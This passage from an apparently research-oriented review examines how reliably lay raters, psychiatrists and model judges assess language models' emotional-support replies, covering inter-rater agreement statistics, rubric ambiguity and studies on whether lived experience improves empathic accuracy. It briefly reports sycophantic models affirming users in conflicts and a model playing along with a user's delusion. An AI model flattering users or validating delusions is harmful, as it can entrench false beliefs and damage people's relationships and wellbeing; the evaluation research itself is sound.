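Chi and colleagues then recruited 94 US adults through Prolific, a website for research participants. Each person read one post with its three replies, marked the nine behaviours and rated how helpful and desirable each reply was. The participants did not know that a model had written the replies. About three people rated each of 90 replies. Two expert raters with counselling training had independently marked 60 of these, and the main test used only the cases on which both experts agreed.

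The experts agreed that one of the three Endorse behaviours was present in 30 instances. A majority of lay raters marked 18 of these (60%), but with so few instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. Where both experts saw no such behaviour, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time (the specificity).

A hypothetical set of 100 items illustrates these rates. Each item is one behaviour in one reply, and endorsement is present in 30 of them.

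| | Endorsement present | Endorsement absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay majority marks it | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| Lay majority does not mark it | 12 | 60 | 72 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

A developer who reviewed only the 28 marked items would find 18 real cases and 10 false alarms, and would miss the other 12 real cases. When endorsement is rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the marked items. If only 10 of the 100 items contained endorsement, the same rates would give 6 cases caught, 4 missed and about 13 false alarms, so about two-thirds of the marks would be wrong.

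Chi and colleagues call this a blind spot, but their figures for the other two sets suggest a milder description:

| Set | Marked when present | Marked when absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 86% | 41% | 45 points |
| Reframe | 67% | 20% | 47 points |
| Endorse | 60% | 14% | 46 points |

Lay majorities distinguished between the presence and absence of a feature about equally well in all three sets. They caught more soothing largely because they were more willing to report it, including where the experts saw none. They were more cautious about reporting endorsement, so some of the 12 missed cases might be caught if one lay rater's suspicion, rather than a majority's, were enough to flag a reply. That would also produce more false alarms.

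Individual lay raters were much less consistent about how strong the endorsement was. The ICC for a single rater was 0.08 for Endorse, compared with 0.29 for Soothe and 0.27 for Reframe. At 0.08, averaging three raters gives a reliability of only about 0.21, and averaging 30 gives about 0.72. These figures are rough, since the data are compatible with an ICC of zero. Endorsement was also the least common of the three, which tends to lower the ICC.

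The 60% figure makes the experts look like a more reliable standard here than they are. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for Soothe but only 0.40 (plausible range 0.04 to 0.64) for Endorse. Restricting the test to cases on which both experts agreed removes the most disputed ones. Lay raters might miss a larger share of subtle endorsement than of the clear cases that remain.

An ambiguity in the scoring rules could have the opposite effect. The lowest grade for stating guesses as fact describes a reply that only repeats the writer's interpretation as the writer's own view, such as "So from where you're standing, it felt deliberate." The rules label this grade as no endorsement, but a sample answer in the model judges' instructions counts such a reply as stating a guess as fact. If the experts also counted such replies, some of the lay raters' apparent misses were correct.

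### Why the helpfulness ratings barely moved

Lay raters found the three kinds of reply about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, average helpfulness was 2.87 for friend replies, 2.78 for therapist replies and 2.73 for replies without an instruction. Desirability varied slightly more (2.93, 2.67 and 2.77, in the same order), but the differences could be due to chance. When Chi and colleagues asked which role had produced each reply, the raters were still right 48% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing, mainly because they recognised the therapist.

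Raters may have failed to notice the endorsement, or they may have noticed it and not minded. Either would produce these results. Comparing the roles can't show which happened, because each instruction changed several things at once. A rater who likes having someone on their side and also likes a fresh perspective could give the friend and the therapist the same score for different reasons. The difference in endorsement was also small on average, so even raters who disliked endorsement might not have changed the average scores much. A more informative test would be to add one sentence blaming the other person to a single reply and see whether the helpfulness score changes.

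If a developer who relies on helpfulness ratings replaced the therapist instruction with the friend instruction, the model would take sides more often, but the ratings would not reveal the change. Training the model on those ratings would not discourage it either. To detect the change, developers have to ask raters about endorsement directly.

### Which rater for which target

In one study, lay raters came closer than experts to recipients' reports of their feelings, while in the other they missed many cases of a behaviour that experts had confirmed. These results are compatible because the studies compared lay raters against different things. If a developer wants to know whether the siding reply would make the woman feel understood and can't ask her, a lay panel is probably a better substitute than a communication professor. Trained raters are better for judging whether the reply takes her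 side against her sister, and model judges are a plausible alternative. In Chi and colleagues' study, agreement with the experts' average on Endorse was about 0.64 for both model judges and 0.41 for the lay average.

Expertise doesn't settle every question about content, since psychiatrists also disagree with one another. Kumar and colleagues used communication scholars as raters, while Chi and colleagues used people with counselling training. One study used human replies and the other used replies from GPT-5.6. Neither had recipients score replies that experts had marked for endorsement, so it is unclear whether recipients feel better supported when a model agrees with them about who is to blame.

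It is also unclear how much harm endorsement does. Chi and colleagues infer the risk from research on friends who dwell on a problem together and on models that agree too readily with their users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) offers more direct evidence. In one experiment, people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either affirmed their actions or did not. On the study's scale, those with the affirming model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. A second experiment with imagined conflicts found larger effects in the same directions.

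These experiments show that a model's agreement can change what people believe and intend, so endorsement is worth measuring. They did not track whether participants were later worse off, and some people may lose nothing by making less effort to repair a relationship.

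## Clinicians as raters

When people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or hearing voices, a bad reply can do serious harm, so developers often ask psychiatrists and clinical psychologists to rate the replies. These clinicians barely agree with one another in some studies but agree closely in others. This difference probably depends more on what the researchers asked them to rate, and how, than on the clinicians themselves.

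### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 replies from language models and found very little agreement. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages, which the researchers wrote themselves. The messages covered ten kinds of risk, including suicide, hallucinations, eating disorders and ADHD, and varied in how severe the symptoms were and how openly they were described. One message about drinking begins "My after-work routine has gotten a bit more... elaborate these days", while a blunter version includes the phrase "drinking a ton more".

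The psychiatrists practised with the rubric in a 90-minute session, then independently scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The rubric describes each score in words. For example, a reply that scores 2 on empathy is polite but impersonal, and one that scores 4 contains several validating statements. On the two harm factors, 5 means no harm. The table gives the ICC for a single psychiatrist, Krippendorff's alpha, and each psychiatrist's average score.

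| Factor | ICC | Alpha | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
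| Practical advice and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Even on active listening, less than a third of the variance in scores came from differences between the replies. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICCs to between 0.22 and 0.56, which is still too low for decisions about individual replies.

A negative alpha, like the one for boundaries, can occur even if every psychiatrist puts the replies in the same order. It therefore doesn't necessarily mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others systematically scored it low, which is how Jafari and colleagues interpret it. Alpha falls below zero when scores for the same reply differ more, on average, than scores drawn at random from the whole set. This can happen if one psychiatrist marks everything much lower, because two scores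 for the same reply always come from different psychiatrists, whereas two random scores sometimes come from the same one.

Psychiatrist C scored boundaries much lower, giving a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. Jafari and colleagues also point out that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, but C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, so the 96% mostly reflects C's general scoring. By a rough calculation from the published averages, differences between the three psychiatrists' average scores account for about two-thirds of the variance in the boundaries scores. Without those differences, the ICC would be around 0.3, about the same as for active listening.

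Jafari and colleagues measured how far the three scores for each reply were from their average, to see which topics the psychiatrists disagreed about most. The typical distance was 0.60 points for suicidal thoughts and for hallucinations, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The six replies with the largest disagreements all concerned suicide or self-harm, but overall the psychiatrists disagreed nearly as much about lower-stakes topics. The difference between suicide and ADHD is probably real, but it is only 0.14 points (plausible range 0.02 to 0.26) and is based on 36 replies per topic.

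### What the psychiatrists were looking for

Jafari and colleagues then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A put safety first, asked "could this hurt someone?" of every reply, and generally passed replies that avoided harm even if they did little else. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried about a safe reply "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context and how little a model knows about the user's life, and so gave high marks for boundaries only when a reply said outright that it came from an AI and not a professional.

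These standards can lead to different scores for the same reply. In one of the study's messages, a man says he is drinking more, struggling at work and under pressure from his wife to cut back. Suppose a model answers: "That sounds like a hard few months, and it can't have been easy to write down. A doctor could check how the drinking is affecting you and help you cut down safely. Could you book an appointment this week?" A told the interviewers that a reply has suitable boundaries if it doesn't claim to be therapy and suggests professional help, so A might give this one a 4. C would probably give it a 2 because it never mentions that the writer is talking to an AI, and the average would then be 3, a score neither psychiatrist would choose.

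Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement between psychiatrists is principled. They argue that both positions are defensible in psychiatry, so further discussion could produce agreement only if one psychiatrist gave up their clinical philosophy.

But the rubric may have caused part of this disagreement. It describes a 4 as clearly stating the model's role and recommending professional care, and a 2 as lacking a disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans. The invented reply recommends care but doesn't state the model's role or diagnose anything, so it fits half of each description. If the researchers had asked separately whether the reply identifies itself as an AI and whether it recommends professional care, A and C would probably have given the same two answers. They would still disagree about how much a disclaimer matters, but a developer could decide that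 once, explicitly, instead of leaving it implicit in hundreds of scores.

### How much of the disagreement is principled

The evidence that the raters disagreed on principle is good for boundaries, where C's explanation in the interview matches a very large and consistent gap in the scores. It is weaker elsewhere, partly because only one rater represented each outlook. C's low marks could come from a concern with culture or from a habit of marking harshly, and another psychiatrist with the same concern might score like A. The interviews also took place after the scoring and included questions about why ratings differed, and people can usually find a respectable reason for a score they have already given.

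The harm scores also fit the account less well than Jafari and colleagues suggest. They write that C saw the most potential harm in the replies, and they treat this and C's low marks for quality as parts of a coherent outlook. But a 5 in their rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C, who averaged 4.73 and 4.78, saw the least harm of the three psychiatrists. If high scores did mean harm, all three would have judged the typical reply close to lethal. B, who gave middling marks overall, saw the most harm. C may still have a consistent view, though not the one the paper describes, since a reply can lack a disclaimer and hurt nobody.

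The psychiatrists also didn't score any reply twice, so the study can't separate differences in outlook from inconsistency. On active listening, their averages were within 0.4 points of one another, so steady differences in strictness explain little of the low ICC. The rest of the disagreement could come from subtler differences in what each psychiatrist values, or from the same psychiatrist scoring the same reply differently from one week to the next.

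Some of the disagreement probably came from missing information. B described having to imagine who would receive each reply, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." A clinician can ask a real patient another question, but a rater who sees only one message and one reply has to guess. Two raters can guess differently even if they share the same clinical principles. Jafari and colleagues warn that longer conversations might also bring new things to disagree about.

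This difficulty remains even with scales designed for therapists. The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, for example, is meant for whole sessions, in which the rater can hear how the client responds. Jafari and colleagues based their rubric partly on a coding scheme for motivational interviewing, but they note that clinical frameworks assume ongoing care and don't transfer directly to a single reply.

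### The effect of a narrow range

Low ICCs can also mean that the replies were too alike in quality. Current models rarely give a terrible answer to a single message. In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (Badawi, Laskar and colleagues, 2026), two raters with psychiatric training scored 4,500 replies from nine models, several of them small. The average score was 4.29 out of 5, and the average for safety was 4.89.

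Suppose that disagreement and error add a variance of 0.6 to psychiatrists' scores. If all the replies are fairly good, real differences in quality might add only 0.2, making the ICC 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25. If the same psychiatrists disagree just as much but rate a set that also contains dangerous replies, differences in quality might add 1.8, making the ICC 1.8 / (1.8 + 0.6), or 0.75.

In Jafari and colleagues' study, the psychiatrists' scores typically differed from their average by about half a point, which is not a large disagreement on a five-point scale. They might well have agreed that an openly dangerous reply was worse than any of the 360 in the study. But their scores are still not a good way for a developer to choose between good models, because those models' replies would fall within the same narrow range.

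Jafari and colleagues object to averaging because the result represents nobody's clinical judgement, and the range doesn't affect that objection. It matters most when psychiatrists rank replies differently. C's steady 2s for boundaries barely affect which model comes first, but they would matter a great deal if a developer approved only models that scored above 3.

### Clinicians who agreed

The company Spring Health has developed VERA-MH, an automated safety test in which one language model plays a user who may be at risk of suicide, a chatbot responds, and a model judge rates the conversation. The company has checked the judge's ratings against clinicians' ratings twice, first in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) and then in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026).

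| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 15 | 6 |
| Conversations | 75 | 90 |
| Clinicians per conversation | At least 3 | 3 |
| Preparation | Limited training | Training, practice and feedback between batches |
| Pairs of ratings that differed | 57% | 17% |

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 in the second attempt. Between the two attempts, the company revised the rubric, reduced the number of possible ratings from five to four, gave clinicians a form with 30 specific items and trained them more thoroughly. Because it made these changes together, there is no way to tell which helped most, but the result does show that agreement can improve after a low first attempt.

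Bentley and colleagues' clinicians also judged a much wider range of behaviour than Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists. They rated 31% of the items as best practice, 34% as suboptimal and 24% as having a high potential for harm. Many of the failures were concrete, such as never asking a user who hinted at suicide whether they were thinking about it. Two clinicians can agree much more easily on whether a transcript contains that question than on a score for empathy.

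The alpha of 0.77 covers five dimensions, and only one of them measures whether the chatbot was supportive. Pooling the dimensions can also raise alpha. If chatbots usually do badly at confirming risk and better at staying within their role, clinicians' agreement on that pattern raises alpha even if they disagree about which chatbot did better. When the clinicians disagreed, they most often split between best practice and high potential for harm, because the rubric gives the worst rating for a single harmful behaviour.

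All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that shared company practices may have increased agreement. Jafari and colleagues raise a related concern that, after long training, ratings can reflect conformity to a group rather than independent judgement. This objection is fair if the aim is to find out what psychiatrists in general think. But a developer checking whether a chatbot follows a particular rule needs raters to conform to that rule, although their conformity doesn't show that the rule is good.

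With advice from three psychologists and two psychiatrists, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, drew up seven yes-or-no questions about replies to people with psychosis, such as whether the reply validates a delusion or fails to suggest professional help. Two people without clinical training then answered the questions for 64 replies. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80, although the researchers had already rewritten questions on which raters disagreed in three practice cases.

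Some of the replies were again very bad. When a person claimed the power to grant wishes and saw enemies in the form of green shadows, Llama advised them to create "a protective barrier" against these enemies. A rater without medical training could see that this goes along with the delusion. Answers to less obvious questions were harder to reproduce. When three model judges voted, their answers matched the human answers almost perfectly on whether a reply recommended professional help (0.97) but poorly on whether it embellished a delusion (0.34).

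OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies about serious mental health situations and agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI calls this fair reliability, but the figures are harder to compare with other results because they aren't corrected for chance. If clinicians called half the replies undesirable, kappa, which corrects for chance, would be about 0.42 to 0.54, close to the typical figure for the communication experts in the previous section. If they called only a fifth undesirable, it would be 0.09 to 0.28, no better than Jafari and colleagues' results.

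The highest coefficients come from MentalAlign-70k, a set of ratings described in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025). Three experts with psychiatric training and four model judges scored replies to 1,000 messages on seven qualities. The researchers averaged each responding model's scores over all the messages, then checked whether each judge ranked nine models as the experts did. The ICCs, which ignored differences in how strictly the judges and experts scored, were 0.85 to 0.95 for guidance, 0.84 to 0.91 for empathy and 0.26 to 0.69 for safety. These figures compare model judges with experts, so they do not show that clinicians agree with one another.

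Averaging over so many messages removes most of the random error in scores for single replies. It is much easier to agree that GPT-4o (4.60 for empathy) is generally warmer than the small model Qwen-3-4B (3.62) than to agree on how warm one particular reply is. The experts' average safety scores for the nine models ran only from 4.46 to 4.96, and this narrow range may help explain the poor results for safety. The estimates are also imprecise because there are only nine models to rank. For GPT-4o as a judge of empathy, the plausible range is 0.33 to 0.89.

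### Two clinical standards for the same reply

Close agreement between raters does not show that they were asked the right questions. OpenAI's announcement offers a reply as an example of improved behaviour. The user believes aircraft are targeting them and putting thoughts into their head. The model tells the user that no aircraft or outside force can do this, suggests exercises such as naming five visible objects, recommends talking to a professional or a friend, and then asks which part is most frightening.

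Going by the wording of Reese and colleagues' questions, this reply does well to recommend professional help and to avoid validating the delusion, but it would probably fail on three other points. It challenges the delusion, which Reese and colleagues consider unhelpful because the user may look for evidence to defend it. It gives practical advice, although nobody has shown that models can advise people with psychosis safely. It also invites the user to say more about the delusion, which could strengthen it.

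Clinicians helped develop both standards. More than 170 contributed to OpenAI's work, though the company doesn't say how many of them approved this reply. Reese and colleagues themselves cite guidance that encourages clinicians to help patients re-evaluate their beliefs and consider other explanations, which is closer to what OpenAI's model attempts. If two teams of raters each used a different standard, the raters within each team could agree perfectly while the teams reached opposite verdicts on the reply. Choosing between the standards would require evidence about how such replies affect the people who receive them.

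### What a weak reference does to a model judge

Developers often test a model judge by comparing its scores with those of clinicians. If the clinicians' scores are unreliable, even an excellent judge will match them poorly. When the errors in both sets of scores are random, the attenuation formula describes the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of clinicians' scores × reliability of judge's scores)

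Suppose a single psychiatrist's scores have a reliability of 0.25, close to Jafari and colleagues' overall figure of 0.27, and the judge's scores have a reliability of 0.9. Even if the true correlation is 1, the observed correlation between the two sets of scores will be only √(0.25 × 0.9), or about 0.47. A developer who sees a correlation of 0.40 might reject a judge whose true correlation with quality is 0.84.

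Averaging ratings from more psychiatrists raises the limit. The average of three would have a reliability of 0.50, which allows a correlation of up to 0.67, and the average of ten would allow about 0.83. The same effect explains why Bentley and colleagues' model judge agreed more closely with the clinicians' majority rating (0.81) than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.77). A majority of three is a steadier target than any one clinician. The judge was not better than the clinicians, and when the researchers counted it as one more rater, overall agreement was 0.76.

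The formula also requires a reliability estimate that ignores constant differences in strictness between raters, because correlation ignores them. The ICCs that Jafari and colleagues report count those differences as disagreement. Using their ICC of 0.087 for boundaries would set the limit at 0.28. The rough estimate of 0.3, which excludes differences in strictness, gives a limit of about 0.52.

Systematic disagreement causes a deeper problem, because the formula assumes that a clinician's errors are unrelated to anything the judge responds to. Suppose psychiatrist A scores boundaries only by whether a reply recommends professional care, and psychiatrist C only by whether it says that it comes from an AI. They score four replies:

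| Recommends care | Says it is an AI | A | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Yes | No | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| No | Yes | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| No | No | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The correlation between A's and C's scores is zero. If the disagreement were random error, their reliability would also be zero, and no judge could match either of them better than chance. But a judge that only checks for the words "I'm an AI" would correlate perfectly with C, not at all with A, and at 0.71 with their average. None of these correlations shows how well the judge measures good boundaries, because A and C don't agree on what those are. Correcting the 0.71 for unreliability would make it more misleading, because the correction would treat a difference in standards as random error around a single right answer.

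The average gives the two middle replies the same score, although each psychiatrist rates one clearly higher than the other and they disagree about which. The choice of reference also affects training, because a model trained on C's scores would learn to add a disclaimer to everything, and one trained on A's would learn to send people to a doctor.

Jafari and colleagues recommend asking clinicians to state their clinical outlook before they start and keeping the scores from different outlooks separate. A developer could then report how closely a model judge's scores match those from each outlook. The developer would need several clinicians per outlook, each scoring some replies twice, to distinguish the effect of an outlook from one person's habits.

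## Does similar experience make a more accurate judge?

One of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study described having to imagine who would receive each reply. Someone who has lived through the same kind of trouble might have less to imagine, which is a reason to choose raters for their lived experience as well as their training. The full argument has three premises:

1. A rater who has never been in the recipient's situation lacks knowledge about it that the message doesn't supply.
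2. The rater fills the gap with their own imagined reaction and so misjudges how the recipient feels.
3. This error changes which reply the rater prefers.

The woman who missed her mother's birthday lunch had been up for three nights with a baby. A rater without children might think of these as three late nights, decide that she is overreacting to her sister, and choose the reply that asks what her sister knows. A parent might remember how little they could cope with after nights like that, and choose the reply that asks nothing of her.

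Most people believe that having had a similar experience helps someone understand another person's emotions. Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020), in *Different faces of empathy*, asked participants in two studies whether people with a similar experience would understand someone's emotions better, worse or equally well. In one study 77% said better, and in the other 81% did. The researchers had expected this too.

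Recruiting raters with lived experience helps only if they make fewer errors than other raters. Like other raters, they can judge a response by their own reactions, which are probably more vivid.

### Guessing what a speaker feels

Psychologists test this by measuring empathic accuracy. A speaker describes a real event on video and rates their own feelings, and viewers then guess what the speaker felt. Hodges and colleagues (2010) used new mothers as speakers, in a study that Israelashvili and colleagues call the only direct test before their own. The viewers were 20 women who had never been mothers, 20 who were pregnant with their first child and 20 who had just given birth to their first.

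Women whose experience was closer to the speakers' felt more concern for them, and the speakers perceived more empathy in these women's responses. But these women were no more accurate at reading the speakers' feelings, and the new mothers projected their own experiences onto the speakers. This suggests that a speaker can feel better understood by someone who is no better at reading her feelings, though with only 20 women in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage in accuracy.

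Israelashvili and colleagues ran four larger studies, with 803 participants in total. Each participant watched videos of young women describing something bad that had happened to them, such as a parent's illness or signs that a partner was cheating. Participants then rated how strongly the speaker felt each of ten emotions, from 0 to 6, and how familiar they themselves were with that kind of experience. The researchers measured accuracy by how far the emotion ratings were from the speaker's own.

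Participants with more similar experience were less accurate in all four studies. In the pooled results, someone whose familiarity was one standard deviation above average was about 0.37 standard deviations less accurate (plausible range 0.26 to 0.49). In the first two studies, the pattern appeared only among participants told to focus on the speaker's feelings, but in the last two it appeared regardless of instructions. The first two studies also counted the experiences of friends and relatives as familiarity. In the last two, Israelashvili and colleagues asked only about first-hand experience and found the same pattern.

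### Reasons to doubt that experience does harm

The way people use rating scales could produce some of this result. As with weighted kappa, a viewer who sees the right pattern but rates every emotion too high counts as less accurate. If that viewer also gives higher ratings on the familiarity question, they will look both more experienced and less accurate. The main analyses did not adjust for each person's overall rating level.

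Careless clicking is a less likely explanation. Random answers to the familiarity question would average 3, well above the first study's average of 1.90, so careless participants in that study would have looked unusually experienced. But the association also appeared in the last two studies, where the averages were 2.88 and 2.80 and careless participants would have looked typical.

In a smaller study, *Experience similarity, mindful awareness, and accurate interpersonal understanding* (2022), young women watched one speaker tell a story and moved a slider to show how they thought she was feeling from moment to moment. Accuracy was the correlation between a viewer's ratings and the speaker's own, so it did not depend on how high or low the viewer's ratings were overall. The 31 viewers who reported a similar experience were less accurate than the 41 who did not, and the difference was about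 as large as that between correlations of 0.53 and 0.60. They also got about three fewer of the story's 66 facts right when they retold it.

These differences were barely statistically significant and came from a single story. Only one viewer said she had been through the same experience as the speaker, while the others chose "a kind of similar experience". A partial match may be especially misleading, because the viewer strongly remembers something that differed in important ways.

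In both this study and Israelashvili and colleagues', people watched the video before answering questions about similarity. Someone who missed the details of a story may find it easier to believe that the same thing once happened to them, because the details distinguish one break-up from another. Poor understanding could therefore cause the sense of similarity rather than result from it. Hodges and colleagues' study avoids this problem, because whether a woman has a baby doesn't depend on how well she followed a video, and it found no difference in accuracy. So there is fairly good evidence that similar experience doesn't make people much more accurate, and weaker evidence that it makes them less accurate.

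*Victims of Bullying* (Franzen, de Jong and colleagues, 2021) provides little evidence either way. It compared 20 teenagers who had been bullied at school with 20 who had not, and found no reliable difference in empathic accuracy (average correlations of 0.16 and 0.11). But the videos were about other events, such as the end of a relationship or a friend's death, so the victims had no special experience of what the speakers described. On the negative videos, both groups' average correlations were slightly below zero, so on average neither group tracked the speakers' feelings.

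### Projection and distress

The same studies suggest one reason experience doesn't help more. In one, Israelashvili and colleagues had half the participants rate how they themselves would feel before rating the speaker's feelings. These participants were less accurate, by a total of 1.3 points across the ten emotions. The effect is small, but it is better evidence of cause than the link with familiarity, because the researchers decided who rated their own feelings first. Thinking about their own reaction seems to have made people worse at judging what the speaker felt.

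Relying on one's own reaction sometimes helps. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) cites an experiment in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed that their partner agreed with them. This assumption works when two people react alike. It is riskier in judging emotional support because the research on friends, relatives and colleagues found that people differ widely in whom they find supportive. A mother who wanted everyone to leave her alone after three bad nights may be sure that this recipient wants the same.

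Personal distress may be another source of error. In their last study, Israelashvili and colleagues asked participants how each video made them feel. People with similar experience felt more upset and overwhelmed, and people who felt this way were less accurate. People with similar experience also felt more sympathy and concern, which went with slightly better accuracy. The overall association between experience and accuracy was −0.32, which the researchers divided into three parts:

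| Route from similar experience to accuracy | Association |
|---|---|
| Through distress | −0.19 |
| Through concern | +0.06 |
| Not explained by either | −0.19 |

Israelashvili and colleagues suggest that similar experience could help people who can control their distress, but their figures don't support this. Without the distress route, the other two would still add up to −0.13, so people with similar experience would still be slightly less accurate. The breakdown is also correlational, and someone who gives high ratings to everything would report both more distress and more familiarity.

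### Feeling accurate

Similar experience makes people feel that they understand. Gerace, Day and colleagues (2015), in *Perspective Taking and Empathy*, asked 154 volunteers to take the perspective of someone in a difficult situation with another person. Those who had been in similar situations found this easier, and those who found it easier thought they had understood the person more accurately. The study did not measure how accurate they actually were.

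In an experiment with couples, described below, Eyal and colleagues found no reliable correlation between how confident people were that they knew their partner's opinions and how many they got right. Developers therefore shouldn't give a rater's scores extra weight because the rater is sure of them or says "I've been there".

### Imagining, sharing and asking

Few developers can find a rater with the right experience for every message. It is easier to tell raters to imagine being the person asking for help. Eyal and colleagues tested such instructions in 25 experiments. They typically told people to put themselves "into the other person's shoes as if you were that person".

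In the first 15 experiments, people saw photographs or short videos of strangers and named the emotion in a face or posture, or decided whether a smile was fake or a statement was a lie. Those told to take the other person's perspective reported trying harder to do so and generally took longer, but they were slightly less accurate than those given no instruction (by 0.26 standard deviations). In the first experiment, for example, they identified 17.9 of 24 faces correctly on average, compared with 19.1.

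The next nine experiments gave people more information. Participants predicted the tastes and opinions of a partner or of a stranger they had just met, or another person's views after a simulated job appraisal. The instruction made them slightly less accurate on one measure and made no reliable difference on two others. The safest conclusion is that imagining didn't help, since the results varied too much between experiments to show consistent harm.

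In the last experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would respond to 20 statements, such as whether they would like to spend a year in London or Paris. Some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements.

| Preparation | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought they had right |
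|---|---|---|
| No special preparation | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half the statements (two groups) | 6.4 and 7.4 | 13.5 and 14.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

People predicted opinions better after hearing them, as one would expect, but those who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. The researchers had chosen largely unrelated statements, so hearing someone's answer about travel didn't help people predict that person's opinion of the police. People also had little idea how much asking had helped them, and everyone greatly overestimated their score.

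Sharing the other person's situation can also make a judge more accurate. In *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective* (Zhou, Majka and Epley, 2017), participants estimated a stranger's emotional reactions to 50 pictures, either by watching the stranger's face or by looking at the same pictures. According to Chicago Booth's *Understanding Other People Requires ‘Being’ Them, Not Reading Them*, participants were more accurate when they knew what the stranger was looking at, although they expected the face to be more useful.

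This result seems to conflict with the studies of similar experience, but the two kinds of study gave people different information. Someone who looks at the same picture sees exactly what the stranger saw, and many pictures affect most people similarly. A rater's own break-up involved a different partner and different circumstances, and it may have happened years ago. Knowing the recipient's situation does help, as the argument for experienced raters assumes, but remembering a similar one is an unreliable substitute.

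### What this means for instructions to raters

In their experiments, Eyal and colleagues never asked people to read a message from someone in distress. Israelashvili and colleagues came closer by using speakers who described real troubles at some length. They told some participants to imagine how the speaker felt and others to imagine being in her situation, but neither instruction changed average accuracy in any of the four studies. So there is little reason to expect that telling raters to imagine being the help-seeker will improve their guesses about her feelings.

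The instruction may also change what the rating measures. When raters imagine missing the birthday lunch and say how satisfied they would be with a reply, they are reporting their own preferences, which this woman may not share.

Raters would probably gain more from facts about the recipient. Before scoring the replies, they could read a note from the woman explaining that her sister has belittled her for years, or that the two are normally close. But going by the experiment with couples, the note would mainly help with questions it addresses. To judge reliably whether she would find a reply supportive, raters would need to know what she thinks of replies like it, and it would be simpler to have her rate the reply herself.

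### From feelings to preferences between replies

The experiments above measured how accurately people guessed feelings, tastes and opinions. Participants didn't judge which of two replies would help, so the experiments don't test the premise that misjudging a recipient's feelings leads a rater to prefer the wrong reply.

Similar experience may often not make a rater more accurate. A rater comparing two replies to a woman in conflict with her sister could badly underestimate how hurt she is and still choose the reply she would choose, because the error affects the rater's view of both replies equally. Another rater could guess every emotion correctly and choose the wrong reply, because the woman could be sad and angry whether she wants an ally against her sister or a way to make peace with her.

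Experience could also affect a rater's preference by changing how the rater judges the recipient. *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* (Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren, 2015) found that people who had been through a distressing event, such as bullying, were harsher on someone who failed to endure a similar one than were people who had never experienced it or were going through it at the time. In one of the four studies, the researchers created the distressing event themselves, so the effect doesn't depend only on what kind of people end up in such situations. According to an abstract of the paper in a library record, the effect occurs because people who have come through an event see it as less difficult.

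A mother who got through the same sleepless weeks and still went to every family lunch might therefore have less sympathy for this woman than a rater with no children. She might prefer the questioning reply because she thinks the woman should pull herself together, regardless of whether it would help. A mother who is up every night with her own baby might react differently, so a developer who recruits raters for lived experience should record whether that experience is current or past.

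The harshness depends on how well the other person is coping. People who had overcome a hardship were more compassionate than others towards someone who was coping with it successfully, according to a summary of the research by the University of Florida's Real Good Center. But messages to chatbots often come from people who feel that they are not coping.

Familiarity alone may have a similar effect. *More experiences make people less empathetic to the inexperienced, study finds* (Granados, 2014) reports Duke University research in which people with more experience found it harder to empathise with those who had less. If this also applies to raters, someone who has been through several break-ups may be a poor judge of a reply to a teenager going through their first.

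The closest evidence on which words help comes from *Social Support for the Bereaved* (Lehman, Ellard and Wortman, 1986), in which 94 bereaved people described what others had done that helped or didn't help. They most often named contact with someone in a similar position and chances to express their feelings as helpful, and advice and encouragement to recover as unhelpful. A comparison group of 100 people described what they would do or say to help a bereaved person, and most of their answers fell into the categories that the bereaved people had found helpful.

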